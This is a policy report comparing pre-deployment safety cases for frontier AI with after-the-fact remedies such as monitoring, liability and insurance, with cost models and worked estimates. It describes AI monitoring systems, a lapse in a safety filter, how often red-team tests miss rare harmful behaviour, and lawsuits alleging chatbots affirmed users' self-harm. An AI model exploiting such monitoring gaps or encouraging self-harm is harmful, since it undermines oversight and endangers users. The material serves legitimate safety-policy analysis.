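# Safety cases or after-the-fact remedies for AI: when lower upfront costs justify the risk

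## What are safety cases, and what are the alternatives that act after deployment?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and aerospace, rail and car makers later took it up. Since 2024, researchers and some companies have proposed it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The alternative is an ex post approach, which controls risk and deals with harm after deployment through monitoring, withdrawal, penalties or liability. This saves the money and time needed to assess every system beforehand, including those that would have harmed nobody, but it means accepting a risk that nobody has checked.

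OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example of a system that raises the choice between requiring a safety case and acting after deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk policy. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model can hold it back until there is a convincing argument that its safeguards will keep attackers from using that ability, or release it, watch for attacks and cut off customers who attempt them. A government can also demand the argument before release or wait and act on what happens. US authorities acted after release that summer in the case of Anthropic's Fable 5. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*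 (2026), a regular grading of AI companies, recounts that the Commerce Department ordered the model suspended on national security grounds within days of its public release in June.

### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches one for an imaginary AI model.

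The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and tools, and for extra training that uses about a tenth of the original computing power. Once the model exceeds these limits, the developer has to write a new case.

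The objectives define "safe enough". The sketch treats the risk as unacceptable if the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. This standard is demanding for catastrophes but doesn't cover smaller harms, so a model that contributed to a hundred separate deaths a year could still meet it. Other industries sometimes use a comparison instead of a number. The makers of a self-driving car, for instance, may have to show that it is no more dangerous than a human driver.

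The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. The sketch relies on inability, the claim that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The developer breaks that claim into a list of dangerous capabilities and argues that the model falls short of each one. If a model does have a dangerous capability, the developer must instead argue that outside controls will contain the model, that it reliably behaves well, or that other trusted AI systems have judged it safe. Astra's cyber abilities rule out an inability argument in that domain. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were not yet well-established methods for supporting the other kinds of argument.

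Evidence is whatever supports the claims. The sketch lists capability tests, expert advice on where the danger thresholds lie, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how much more capable later improvements could make the model. These documents are not a safety case on their own, because the reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe and the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough to overturn that assumption.

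Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older engineering tradition, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing it by firing birds into it is one step among many. Safety cases for AI have mostly focused on whether a finished model passes its tests. Starting a safety case at the design stage costs more, and the spending begins earlier, but the case can change what the developer builds, whereas one written at the end can do little except delay or block the release.

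### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

The developer writes the safety case, since it knows the system best. A reviewer then looks for flaws, and a decision-maker approves or refuses the deployment. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence to build or operate.

The leading AI companies mostly keep all three roles in-house. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an internal governance body decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both for OpenAI's leadership. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute's index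 recommends removing the leadership's power to reject that advice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated officer, who then inform the board.

Outsiders have begun to review this work, though they cannot block a release. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Under a licensing system, a regulator could have sent the case back to its writers after a finding like that. In November 2026,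 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and monitoring from inside the company.

### What acts after deployment

The ex post approaches differ in what sets them off and in who ends up paying.

| Approach | When it acts | What triggers it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring with withdrawal | During use, sometimes before serious harm | Signs of misuse or malfunction | The developer, in running costs and lost sales; customers who relied on the system |
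| Regulatory penalty | After an investigation | A broken rule, whether or not anyone was hurt | The developer, to the state |
| Negligence liability | After a lawsuit, often years later | Harm, plus proof that the developer took too little care | The developer, to the victim; if its care was adequate, the victim bears the loss |
| Strict liability | After a lawsuit | Harm that the system caused, however careful the developer was | The developer, to the victim |
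| Insurance | Premiums before the harm, payment after it | A claim that the policy covers | The insurer, out of developers' premiums |

Monitoring is the only one of these that can stop harm already under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own training and testing runs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Safeguards of this kind can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in an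 automated filter related to chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report.

Penalties and lawsuits work mainly by giving companies a reason to prevent harm they would otherwise expect to pay for, and each company can choose the cheapest way to prevent it. *Regulating after the Fact* (Issacharoff, 2007) explains that US securities regulation relies largely on this principle. A company selling shares has to disclose standard information, but it doesn't need a federal licence or the kind of testing a new drug goes through. Enforcement comes later, and much of it is private. Issacharoff cites a study which found that, from 2000 to 2002, investors' class actions recovered twice as much for alleged fraud victims as the government's cases did.

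Issacharoff argues that for this to work, victims need access to an effective tribunal and to the information that would establish liability. Both are easier to get when a share price collapses than when an AI system is one of many causes of a harm. Even so, families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed the users' self-harm.

In a negligence case, a court has to decide how much care was reasonable, which is hard when an industry is young and has few settled practices. Under strict liability, it has to decide only what caused the loss and how large it was. Insurance can accompany either form of liability, and it spreads a large loss over many policyholders and years. The insurer has its own money at stake, so it may demand tests or safeguards before it sells a policy. If it does, an ex post approach also produces an assessment before deployment.

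### A scale between the two

Most real arrangements fall between no assessment and a full safety case. US merger control is one of the lighter ones. Certain companies must notify the government and wait, and they may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond for long enough. Buhl and colleagues describe a similarly light option for AI, in which developers submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to stop them. The regulator would gain knowledge and practice before anyone decided whether to give it more authority.

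Google's framework requires more safety analysis for more capable models. If tests show that a model has reached none of the listed capability levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable without further argument. A model at one of the lower "tracked" levels needs an assessment of its residual risk. At a "critical" level, such as giving substantial help with severe cyberattacks, that assessment must include a safety case. Google can skip the capability assessment for small releases to trusted testers. It may also consider what rival models already offer, reasoning that one more model adds little risk if an equally capable one is available with weaker safeguards. A case based on that comparison can succeed even when the total risk to the public is high.

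A legal system can also combine assessment before release with liability after it. American drug makers must test a product before the Food and Drug Administration will license it, and they face strict liability afterwards. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could later use a safety case to judge whether a developer was negligent in deploying a model. A court could do the same. The safety case would record what the developer knew and which assumptions it relied on, evidence that a plaintiff would otherwise struggle to obtain. A developer who expects this might write a vaguer case.

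### Adoption by late 2026

Written safety policies are common among AI developers, but safety cases are not. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have done so. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published none. A safety policy sets out what a company plans to do across all its models, whereas a safety case has to show that one particular system is safe enough.

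Google has made the firmest commitment to safety cases by name. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a model with critical capabilities would reach general release only if a corporate body approved its safety case. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal it does not claim to have reached. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It proposes requiring structured safety documents much earlier than release, before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

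Anthropic has moved in the other direction on timing. Early versions of its policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They later also required an "affirmative case" on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, once models passed a certain level of research ability, according to Anthropic (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced this with Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover many models at once and do not accompany each release. It still publishes a separate analysis for any publicly deployed model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety, but it will not make a commitment to that standard that holds whatever its competitors do. Anthropic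 argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

### Expected cost, and whose cost it is

Comparing these approaches requires a common measure, and the usual one is expected cost: the probability of each outcome multiplied by its cost, summed over all the outcomes. Suppose a developer plans to release a coding assistant. Over a year there is a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong, a 4.9% chance of a data leak costing $10 million, and a 0.1% chance that criminals use the assistant to bring down a payment network, at a cost of $5 billion. The figures are invented. The expected cost is

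0.049 × $10 million + 0.001 × $5 billion = $0.49 million + $5 million = $5.49 million.

About nine-tenths of the total comes from an outcome that would happen once in a thousand years. A developer could release such products for decades, see nothing worse than a leak, and conclude that the risk was small.

The expected cost also depends on whose losses are counted. If the developer has only $1 billion, it cannot pay more than that, whatever a court awards, and lawyers would call it judgment-proof for the rest. Its own expected cost is $0.49 million plus $1 million, or $1.49 million, even if every victim sues and wins. The other $4 million in expected harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. An assessment that cost $3 million and removed the danger to the payment network would save society $5 million in expected harm but save the developer only $1 million, so a developer that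 considered only its own finances would skip it.

An assessment can also cost society more than it costs the developer. If it delays a useful product by three months, the developer loses three months of sales, but many customers also lose because the product would have been worth more to them than its price. A regulator that counted only the harm it prevented would leave out the customers' loss.

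## When is it cheaper to deploy first and deal with harm afterwards?

Deploying first is cheaper when the expected cost of an assessment is higher than the expected cost of the harm it would prevent. Both are costs to society as a whole, not just to the developer.

If a developer deploys a system straight away, harm occurs with probability p0. The cost is then H, the loss to everyone the system hurts, plus L, the cost of dealing with the harm afterwards. L includes the cost of investigating the accident, withdrawing the system and going to court. It excludes compensation because that only moves money from the developer to victims whose losses are already part of H. The expected cost of deploying first is p0(H + L).

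If the developer assesses the system first, society pays A to make and review the safety case and loses D in benefits while users wait. It also loses F, the expected loss from the chance that a harmless system fails its assessment and never reaches users. The assessment lowers the probability of harm to p1, the residual risk. The expected cost of assessing first is A + D + F + p1(H + L).

Deploying first is therefore cheaper when

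A + D + F > (p0 − p1)(H + L).

The left side is the upfront cost of assessment, and the right side is the expected harm it prevents. Costs the developer would pay either way, such as routine monitoring, cancel out.

### Why only the reduction in risk counts

An assessment is worth paying for only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Comparing its cost with the whole risk overstates its value. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $20 million. If an assessment costs $15 million upfront and halves the risk, it prevents $10 million of expected harm and leaves society $5 million worse off.

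An assessment can prevent harm only if it can change what someone does. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove this for a company that evaluates an AI agent already in use. If the company can't make repairs, or has already decided which ones to make, its expected losses from failures are the same with or without the evaluation, so it is worse off by the evaluation's cost. If the company can respond to the results, the information is worth the reduction in expected losses that comes from choosing repairs after seeing the results instead of before.

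Even someone free to act on an assessment's results also has no reason to pay for it if the best choice is the same whatever it finds. The 2025 paper *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* therefore recommends specifying which decisions hinge on an evaluation before developing it, and gives the decision to deploy a model as an example. Besides deploying the model or withholding it, a developer might fix a fault, add a safeguard or limit who can use the model, and each of these could lower p1. A reviewer with no power over the release, such as METR when it examined Anthropic's risk argument, lowers p1 only if the company acts on its findings.

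### A worked example

The reduction in risk is the product of three probabilities: the chance that the system has a dangerous defect, the chance that such a defect would do harm, and the chance that the assessment finds it. Suppose these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Without an assessment, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the developer repairs every defect that the reviewers find, half of that risk disappears, and the reduction is

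0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01.

Suppose also that the safety case costs $5 million, the delay costs $16 million and the expected loss from wrongful blocks is $9 million, for a total upfront cost of $30 million. These figures are invented, and real ones vary widely. Assessing first then breaks even when the harm, including the cost of dealing with it, is $30 million ÷ 0.01 = $3 billion.

If the harm would be $500 million, the assessment prevents only $5 million in expected losses, so deploying first saves $25 million. If the harm would be $10 billion, the assessment prevents $100 million in expected losses and saves $70 million overall. Which option is cheaper also depends heavily on how many defects the reviewers find.

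| Share of defects found | Reduction in risk | Break-even harm | Net gain from assessing if harm is $500 million | Net gain from assessing if harm is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 | $15 billion | −$29 million | −$10 million |
| 50% | 0.01 | $3 billion | −$25 million | +$70 million |
| 90% | 0.018 | $1.7 billion | −$21 million | +$150 million |

Even a perfect assessment would cost more than it saves for the $500 million harm, because the expected loss is only $10 million. For the $10 billion harm, the assessment would break even if reviewers found just 15% of defects.

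That may still be hard if the defect rarely appears. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a faulty model would pass a test without giving a single harmful response. With 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test, a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 100 almost never passes. At one in 1,000 it passes 59% of the time, and at one in 10,000 it passes 95% of the time. The test would then detect the defect only 5% of the time, which would raise the break-even harm in the example to about $30 billion. Yet if the one-in-10,000 model answered ten million similar prompts a day, it would still give about a thousand harmful responses daily.

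Longer tests help, but Kaur argues that improving how well tests distinguish safe models from unsafe ones is more efficient. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team would be as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 harmless responses in an ordinary test for a one-in-1,000 fault.

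### Stricter assessments and wrongful blocks

Reviewers can also find more defects by setting a stricter standard, but then more harmless systems fail review. The $9 million for wrongful blocks in the example comes from a 90% chance that the system is harmless, a 5% chance that a harmless system fails, and a $200 million loss if it does. If a stricter standard finds 90% of defects but fails 30% of harmless systems, the expected loss from wrongful blocks rises to $54 million and the total upfront cost to $75 million.

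Neither assessment is worth its cost when the harm is below $3 billion, the point at which the lenient one breaks even. The stricter one finds far more defects, but it now breaks even at about $4.2 billion and becomes the better of the two only above about $5.6 billion.

When a model has to pass every test, screening out flawed versions can take thousands of tests and reject most of the good versions too. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) considers a developer choosing among versions of a model, with 100 flawed versions for every good one. Each test misses 30% of flawed versions and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, and the developer wants 99% of the versions that pass to be good. If the tests make their mistakes independently, eight tests are enough, and about two-thirds of the good versions pass all eight. If the tests tend to miss the same flaws, with a correlation of 0.5,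 the developer needs 5,182 tests, and fewer than one in ten good versions pass. These figures come from a mathematical model, and real tests may behave differently, but they show why adding more of the same kind of test can be an inefficient way to improve safety.

When most systems are harmless, even a fairly accurate assessment produces mostly false alarms. The lenient assessment above would catch half of the defective systems and fail 5% of the harmless ones. If one system in 100 were defective, about ten in every eleven systems that failed would be harmless.

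### Paying for every system or only after harm

Society pays for an assessment every time, but it pays for an investigation or a lawsuit only if something goes wrong.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) uses restaurant sprinklers to show how checking only after harm can cost less than checking beforehand. A $2,000 sprinkler system reduces the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. An inspector who checks beforehand spends that on every restaurant. A court that checks only after a fire spends it on 1% of restaurants, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant. Owners still install sprinklers, because without them they would face a 4% chance of having to pay $100,000, an expected cost of $4,000, which is more than the price of the system.

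Inspecting restaurants at random costs less than inspecting all of them, but still more than relying on courts. With a fine of $100,000, an inspector has to visit at least 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. Courts check fewer restaurants because owners without sprinklers are more likely to have a fire and end up in court. Random inspections have to cover just as many restaurants even when every owner complies.

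Since checks after harm are rare, each one can be more thorough. Shavell notes that a court could consider whether someone had put paper decorations too close to a halogen lamp, a detail that fire regulations might not cover. Fines also require fewer checks if a regulator investigates only after an accident.

Deploying AI first and dealing with harm afterwards saves the most money when there are many systems and each carries little risk. Suppose 1,000 companies each deploy an AI tool for handling invoices, and each tool has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $20 million loss and $5 million in legal and other costs. The expected cost across all the companies is $25 million. Assessing every tool at $200,000 each would cost $200 million, far more than it could save even if it removed the risk completely. To save money, a perfect assessment would have to cost less than $25,000 per tool.

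*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes regulation that fits this reasoning. Systems with minimal consequences could be exempt, and ordinary liability law could cover the vast majority, from spell-checkers to entertainment recommenders. Some systems with significant or severe consequences would need authorisation before they went on the market.

However, low-risk systems can be more dangerous together than they look separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines a similar problem, how many of an AI agent's actions a company should have a person review. If errors stay contained, the company should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise review none. If errors spread through later actions, some review can be worthwhile even when the expected harm per action is low. In one illustrative case,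 that harm is only a third of the review cost, but the company should still review about a fifth of the actions. Many AI products also run on the same model, so a fault in it could affect all of them at once. But a single assessment of the model could also protect all of them, at a much lower cost per product.

The advantage of acting afterwards also depends on a credible threat of having to pay for the harm. A restaurant with only $10,000 to lose would expect to pay $400 for going without sprinklers, so it wouldn't spend $2,000 on them. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists administrative cost as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation, along with who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, and whether it would face a lawsuit at all. Shavell's later paper recommends using both, with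 regulation for a limited list of important precautions and negligence law for the many that regulators would find too expensive to check.

### Weighing wrongful releases against wrongful blocks

The choice can also turn on which mistake would be worse. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares the expected cost of a wrongful block with that of a wrongful release. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, uses the ratio

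(chance the system is harmless × cost of blocking it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of releasing it).

A regulator should permit the system if this ratio is high enough and prohibit it if the ratio is low enough. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor, because the evidence could still justify either decision.

The width of the middle range depends on how well tests can tell harmful systems from harmless ones. In Kaivanto's model, each system gets a risk score, and harmful systems tend to score higher, though the two groups overlap. The regulator blocks any system that scores above a threshold, which it sets to minimise the expected cost of mistakes. The best threshold rises with the ratio until almost every system would pass, and falls with it until almost none would. At either extreme, the regulator would make the same decision whatever the tests showed, so the results would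 have no value.

In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance of a defect, a defect has a 20% chance of doing harm, and a wrongful block costs $200 million. Suppose the tests are weak and give a harmful system a higher score than a harmless one only 64% of the time.

| Harm if the defect does damage | Ratio of expected error costs | Best policy with weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 18 | Permit |
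| $10 billion | 0.9 | Wait and monitor |
| $1 trillion | 0.009 | Prohibit |

Better tests would widen the middle range. If the harmful system got the higher score 92% of the time, the regulator should use the results even for the $500 million harm. The best threshold would then block about a third of harmful systems and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. If the tests were no better than chance, there would be no middle range, and the regulator should permit systems with a ratio above 1 and prohibit those below it. Kaivanto suggests that something similar happens when the public loses trust in science. Each interest group relies on its own view of which mistake is worse, so one group wants to remove all restrictions and another wants to shut the technology down.

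The $1 trillion case also shows that the break-even inequality is incomplete, because it compares only assessing first with deploying first and leaves out refusing deployment altogether. An assessment that finds half of all defects would prevent $10 billion of expected harm for $30 million, but a system that passed would still carry roughly $10 billion of expected harm, far more than the $200 million it is worth. The regulator should refuse the system even if it passes, so there is no point in paying for the assessment.

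Kaur uses the inverse ratio, the cost of a wrongful release divided by the cost of a wrongful block, to calculate how much evidence a developer needs. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as costly as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable before testing, the test results would have to reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable one does so half as often, 915 prompts without a harmful response are enough. If the unsafe model's rate is one in 10,000 and the acceptable model's is still half that, the test needs more than 92,000 prompts.

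Both versions of the ratio require someone to put a cost on each mistake. Kaivanto doubts that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI models, because their possible uses are too open-ended to list. The method is easier to apply to a particular product, such as an AI medical device, although interest groups may still dispute the values. The cost of a wrongful block also depends on what people would use instead. Kaivanto cites the chemicals that replaced CFCs to protect the ozone layer, some of which proved toxic in animal tests.

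### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality is based on costs to society, so a developer looking only at its own finances can reach a different answer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if competing companies face almost no liability, they will spend as little as they can on checking. Competition can also make a company less deterred by a catastrophe, even one that would ruin it. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe costs a company the same amount whether it or a rival causes it, so waiting gives the company no protection and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision to deploy.

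Regulation also affects which products companies try to develop. Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011) account for this in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, which compares authorisation with penalties. If there is a limit on how much a company can pay, they find it best to leave innovations alone when harm is very unlikely, use penalties or lenient authorisation when the risk is moderate, and require strict authorisation when harm is likely. They cite evidence from drug regulation that tougher rules discourage innovation. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, compared with threefold in Britain, and a study of the two countries concluded that tighter American regulation was partly responsible.

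Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, compare a company that looks for harms while developing a product with a regulator that investigates once the product is on sale. They conclude that the main responsibility for investigating should go to whichever can do it at lower cost. But the fines and bans that lead the regulator to act efficiently can remove the company's reason to investigate. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, and can fine the company only with proof of harm, the company gains nothing by looking for that proof.

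The inequality also assumes a single assessment, although people learn more about a system once it is in use. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clearer only after they have begun, when stopping them is costly. The late information and the cost of stopping make it harder to choose between reviewing an activity beforehand and reviewing it later. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, find that liability can be the wrong tool while companies are still learning, because it can discourage activities that greatly benefit other people.

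Assessment results can also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings from 2026. Its reliability changed even between software updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current performance was as large as the biggest change they had seen from any update, though they caution that the estimate is imprecise. A developer in that position has to keep paying for new assessments or accept that the reduction in risk will fade.

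Finally, H is a single sum of money, so the inequality does not distinguish permanent from repairable damage, and it includes deaths only if someone has put a price on them. It also gives a 1% chance of losing $10 billion the same weight as a certain loss of $100 million, although many people would pay more than $100 million to avoid the gamble.

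## What do a safety case and the delay it causes cost?

A safety case for a leading AI model probably costs between $5 million and $10 million. This is a rough estimate from salaries, test budgets and audit fees, because no developer appears to have published the cost of a real one. A month's delay can cost society hundreds of millions of dollars, depending mostly on what people can use while they wait.

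### Managing, documenting and reviewing the risk

A developer pays to manage the risk, which includes looking for hazards and building safeguards. It also pays to write the safety argument and keep the records that support it. Either the developer or the public pays for the review.

Buhl and colleagues argue that a company that already manages its risks well would spend little more on managing them, though it would still have to document its argument. The sociologist Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost‐Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, makes a similar argument about offshore oil. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, American rules required operators to analyse their hazards. Hopkins argues that a safety case would add only a "negligible" burden for an operator that did this conscientiously. But many operators comply properly only when a capable regulator is watching, and they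 would have to spend more. All operators would probably also pay for a larger regulator.

This doesn't settle whether to require safety cases. A safety case that costs little because the company already manages its risks well also prevents little additional harm. The companies that would have to spend the most are often those whose risk could fall the furthest.

The argument also applies less well to frontier AI than to oil. Developers still lack mature methods for showing that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe, so they may have to pay for new research before they can write a safety case. Running safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring system also takes extra computing power.

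### Staff, tests and audits for a frontier model

Some evidence on staff time comes from STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method engineers use to find hazards in aviation, rail and car making. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent that might leak its developer's code. The analyst maps the people and programs that control each part of the system. For every command they can give, the analyst asks what would happen if it never came, was wrong, came at the wrong time or lasted too long, then looks for possible causes. For example, the command to shut the agent down after a leak might come too late, and one possible reason was pressure to finish important research.

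Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known of them at the start. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took five months of one person's full-time work. That would cost about $150,000, based on the $350,000 a year, including overheads, that the American think tank IFP allows for a government technical specialist. A full analysis of a frontier model could cost much more, because Google's pilot was about the reliability of its services and Mylius followed only one of 18 hazards in the AI example.

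Testing is a larger expense. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely tests of new capabilities could cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". Standard tests are cheaper. According to traeai, a website that reposts AI articles, 242 test runs of AI agents cost $46,000, an average of about $190 each, though some cost more than $1,000.

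There is less evidence on the price of outside audits. According to NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, the US Chamber of Commerce put it at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in comments to a US government agency, while another group's comments called the cost modest compared with that of development. The budget of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI audits but doesn't carry them out, gives an idea of what specialists cost. AVERI was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $460,000 per person per year.

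Suppose 20 specialists at that rate spend three months on a safety case, at a cost of $2.3 million. With $2 million for tests and $500,000 for an outside audit, the total is about $5 million, as in the earlier worked example. If the developer pays its staff three times as much, the total is nearly $10 million. Neither figure includes new safeguards or research. By comparison, the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

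### Compliance estimates for the EU and the United States

Estimates for most other AI products are far lower. One often-quoted estimate, from a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and its partners, is that complying with the EU's AI Act adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were about 10% of the total, and only if the company meets none of the requirements already. The Center for Data Innovation had applied the percentage to all AI spending and estimated a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still quotes "up to 17%" without either condition.

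The European estimates suggest that managing risk costs much more than documenting it. CEPS put the cost of a new quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it builds and checks its products, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. European Commission staff expected two of the main documentation duties to cost about €8,000 per AI system. They left quality management systems out of their estimate because most companies making AI already had them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

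The European Commission originally estimated that compliance would cost all providers of high-risk systems together at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that these costs would be 34% higher if companies had to comply before technical standards were ready. The 34% is an average from a survey in which about 40% of companies gave no figure, and the Commission seems to have counted them as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57%.

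The review itself can be fairly cheap. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what the British standards company plans to charge once it has permission to assess AI systems under the Act. Reviewing technical documentation costs €4,356 a day, with a three-day minimum, and reviewing a quality management system costs €2,390 a day. Ten days of documentation review and five days of quality management review would cost about €62,000, including the lowest standard application fee.

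American estimates are mostly in hours of work. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that California's economists expected a risk assessment under the state's privacy rules to take a company 120 hours in the first year. At the average wage they used, this costs $6,768, but hiring a consultant could cost $17,760. Changes to automated decision-making would take another 240 to 360 hours.

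A proposed federal rule would have required frontier developers to report to the government every quarter. Officials estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups said that was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots, whose estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Those estimates are weak evidence, but official ones can be badly wrong too. A 2018 review by the US government's auditors found one paperwork estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

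None of these laws requires anything as demanding as a full safety case for a frontier model, so a safety case would probably cost more than complying with them.

### Budgets of public evaluators

If governments review safety cases, they will need their own specialists. Buhl and colleagues warn that each case needs individual review and considerable judgement, which takes more work than checking whether a company followed a rule. The US government's main body for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress (IFP) compares CAISI's current funding with what it would need to carry out the administration's plans.

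| Evaluator | Annual funding |
|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million |
| CAISI, as requested for 2027 | $27 million |
| CAISI, enough for basic tests and standards (IFP estimate) | $26 million |
| CAISI, enough for all its assigned tasks (IFP estimate) | $84 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million |

The largest part of the $84 million, $24.6 million, is for developing tests and standards. Monitoring AI progress and running the tests would cost another $13.7 million. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

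The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, the government department it belongs to. Dividing its budget by the number of models would overstate the cost of each test, because the budget also pays for research.

Enforcing a lighter law takes fewer people. California's justice department would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for SB 53, which includes reporting of serious AI incidents, according to an analysis for the state legislature.

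Approval in older industries can cost far more. NuScale Power, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, said in 2020 that it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing its design for approval. Some of that was engineering it would have needed anyway. The US aviation regulator said its experts had spent 200,000 hours certifying the Boeing 787, which is about 100 years of work for one person. If AI safety cases had to meet similar standards, $10 million would be much too low.

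### Do templates and reuse lower the cost?

The first safety case should cost more than later ones. Buhl and colleagues expect templates and shared guidance to reduce the cost of documentation. Mylius argues that developers could reuse many parts of an STPA analysis for other threats, and possibly other products, because a map of the system makes it easier to see what a change affects. California's economists expected risk assessments to cost 15–30% as much in later years as in the first. If the first safety case cost $5 million and each later one cost 30% as much, cases for four versions of a model would cost $9.5 million in total instead of $20 million.

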